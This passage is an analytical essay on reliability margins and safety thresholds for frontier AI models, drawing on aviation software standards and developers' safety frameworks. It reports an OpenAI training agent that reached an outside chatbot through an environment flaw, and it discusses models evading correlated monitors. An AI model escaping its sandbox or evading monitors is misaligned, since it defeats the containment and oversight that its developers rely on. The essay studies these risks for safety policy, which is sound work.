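In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't demonstrate such low failure rates by testing software. By the usual rule for a test with no failures, showing a rate below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several independently written programs, because nobody could show that the programs would fail independently.

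Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Suppose a system has run for time T without failing, and before the test every failure rate seemed equally plausible. The chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is

T/(T + s)

When s equals T, this is one half. A thousand hours without a failure thus gives even odds of surviving another thousand, but very little evidence about the next billion. Stronger confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof that the software meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify so much more confidence.

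Aviation deals with the problem partly by not assigning a failure rate to software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, instead requires more thorough development and checking where a fault would be more serious. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

An AI service that handles a billion queries a day reaches three billion in three days, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it is for aircraft software. But someone has to recognize the failures among those queries, and by then users have already suffered any harm. The possible failures are also much harder to list. A regulator can't give each kind of failure a hundredth of the total allowed risk when nobody knows whether there are 100 kinds or 10,000, and each new version of a model may change the list.

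The Princeton researchers recommend borrowing the general approach and using reliability thresholds to help decide whether to release a model. Their agent study supports measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but it doesn't provide the thresholds.

### Margins in developers' safety rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sorts models by capability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked area of risk can't be released until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For the "Critical" threshold, this requirement also applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation. The "sufficiently minimized" standard relies on judgment, so two reviewers could agree on a forecast of 100 failures a day and disagree about whether the safeguards met it.

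Spread also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. If a score of 60 marked the start of the High category, a recipe averaging 57 with a standard deviation of 3 would produce a model above the threshold about one time in six. Testing only the released model is enough to classify it if the test is accurate, but not to plan the safeguards that the developer needs in place before the next run finishes training.

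eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behavior.

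OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. The safeguards are the model's own training, restrictions on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. They overlap, so if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

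Overlapping safeguards provide a margin without a single numerical limit, but their combined strength depends on how correlated their failures are. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100 and fail independently, about one in a million gets past all three. If a model that can evade one monitor can usually evade the others, the combined rate could be close to one in 100. The safeguards can also change between stages. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research, and more on the model's training and on filters in public use. A failure rate measured with one set of safeguards therefore can't simply be applied to the next stage.

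Other developers have used buffers measured in computing power. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for dangerous abilities after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic's policy that year called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase. Such a buffer protects against a model crossing a threshold between two tests. Its size depends on a forecast of how fast abilities grow on average with compute, and it doesn't allow for differences between runs at the same compute.

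### Arguments for and against numerical limits

A numerical margin commits a developer to a claim that others can check, such as "We expect fewer than 20 failures in a million conversations, and will withdraw the model above 100." A vague claim like "the risk is sufficiently minimized" can almost never be proven wrong. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to relax the standard when a release is late. Working through the numbers shows where better evidence would help most. In the first example of this section, five more training runs would have added about one point of margin at 95% confidence, while a more accurate forecast of the average could have added three.

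The main objection is that a precise figure can hide the assumptions behind it. A forecast of one failure in ten million may depend on a straight line fitted to results from ten prompts, an estimate of an AI judge's error rate, and the assumptions that failures are independent and that users behave as they did last year. The usual error bar covers only sampling error. If there is even a 1% chance that one of the assumptions is badly wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000, the expected failure rate is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the forecast, and almost all of it comes from that 1% chance.

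A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to choose favorable tests. They can often lower a measured rate without making the model safer by testing milder prompts, counting fewer kinds of failure or training the model on situations that resemble the test. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the prompts themselves and repeating the measurement after release.

Both arguments are stronger for some kinds of failure than for others. Numerical limits suit failures that are common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate in the meantime, such as wrong answers or unnecessary refusals, because the developer can compare forecasts with outcomes and adjust the margin. For failures that must almost never happen, outcomes come too late to correct the forecast, and a figure such as one in a trillion mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

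In those cases, a developer may gain more by limiting the damage from each failure. On September 20, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in its training environment. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Its new system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and stops a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access. If detection still took 15 minutes, the agent would have outside access for about a tenth as long. Where harm grows in proportion to time, that would reduce the expected damage as much as a tenfold cut in the failure rate, but only if the monitor detects the failure.
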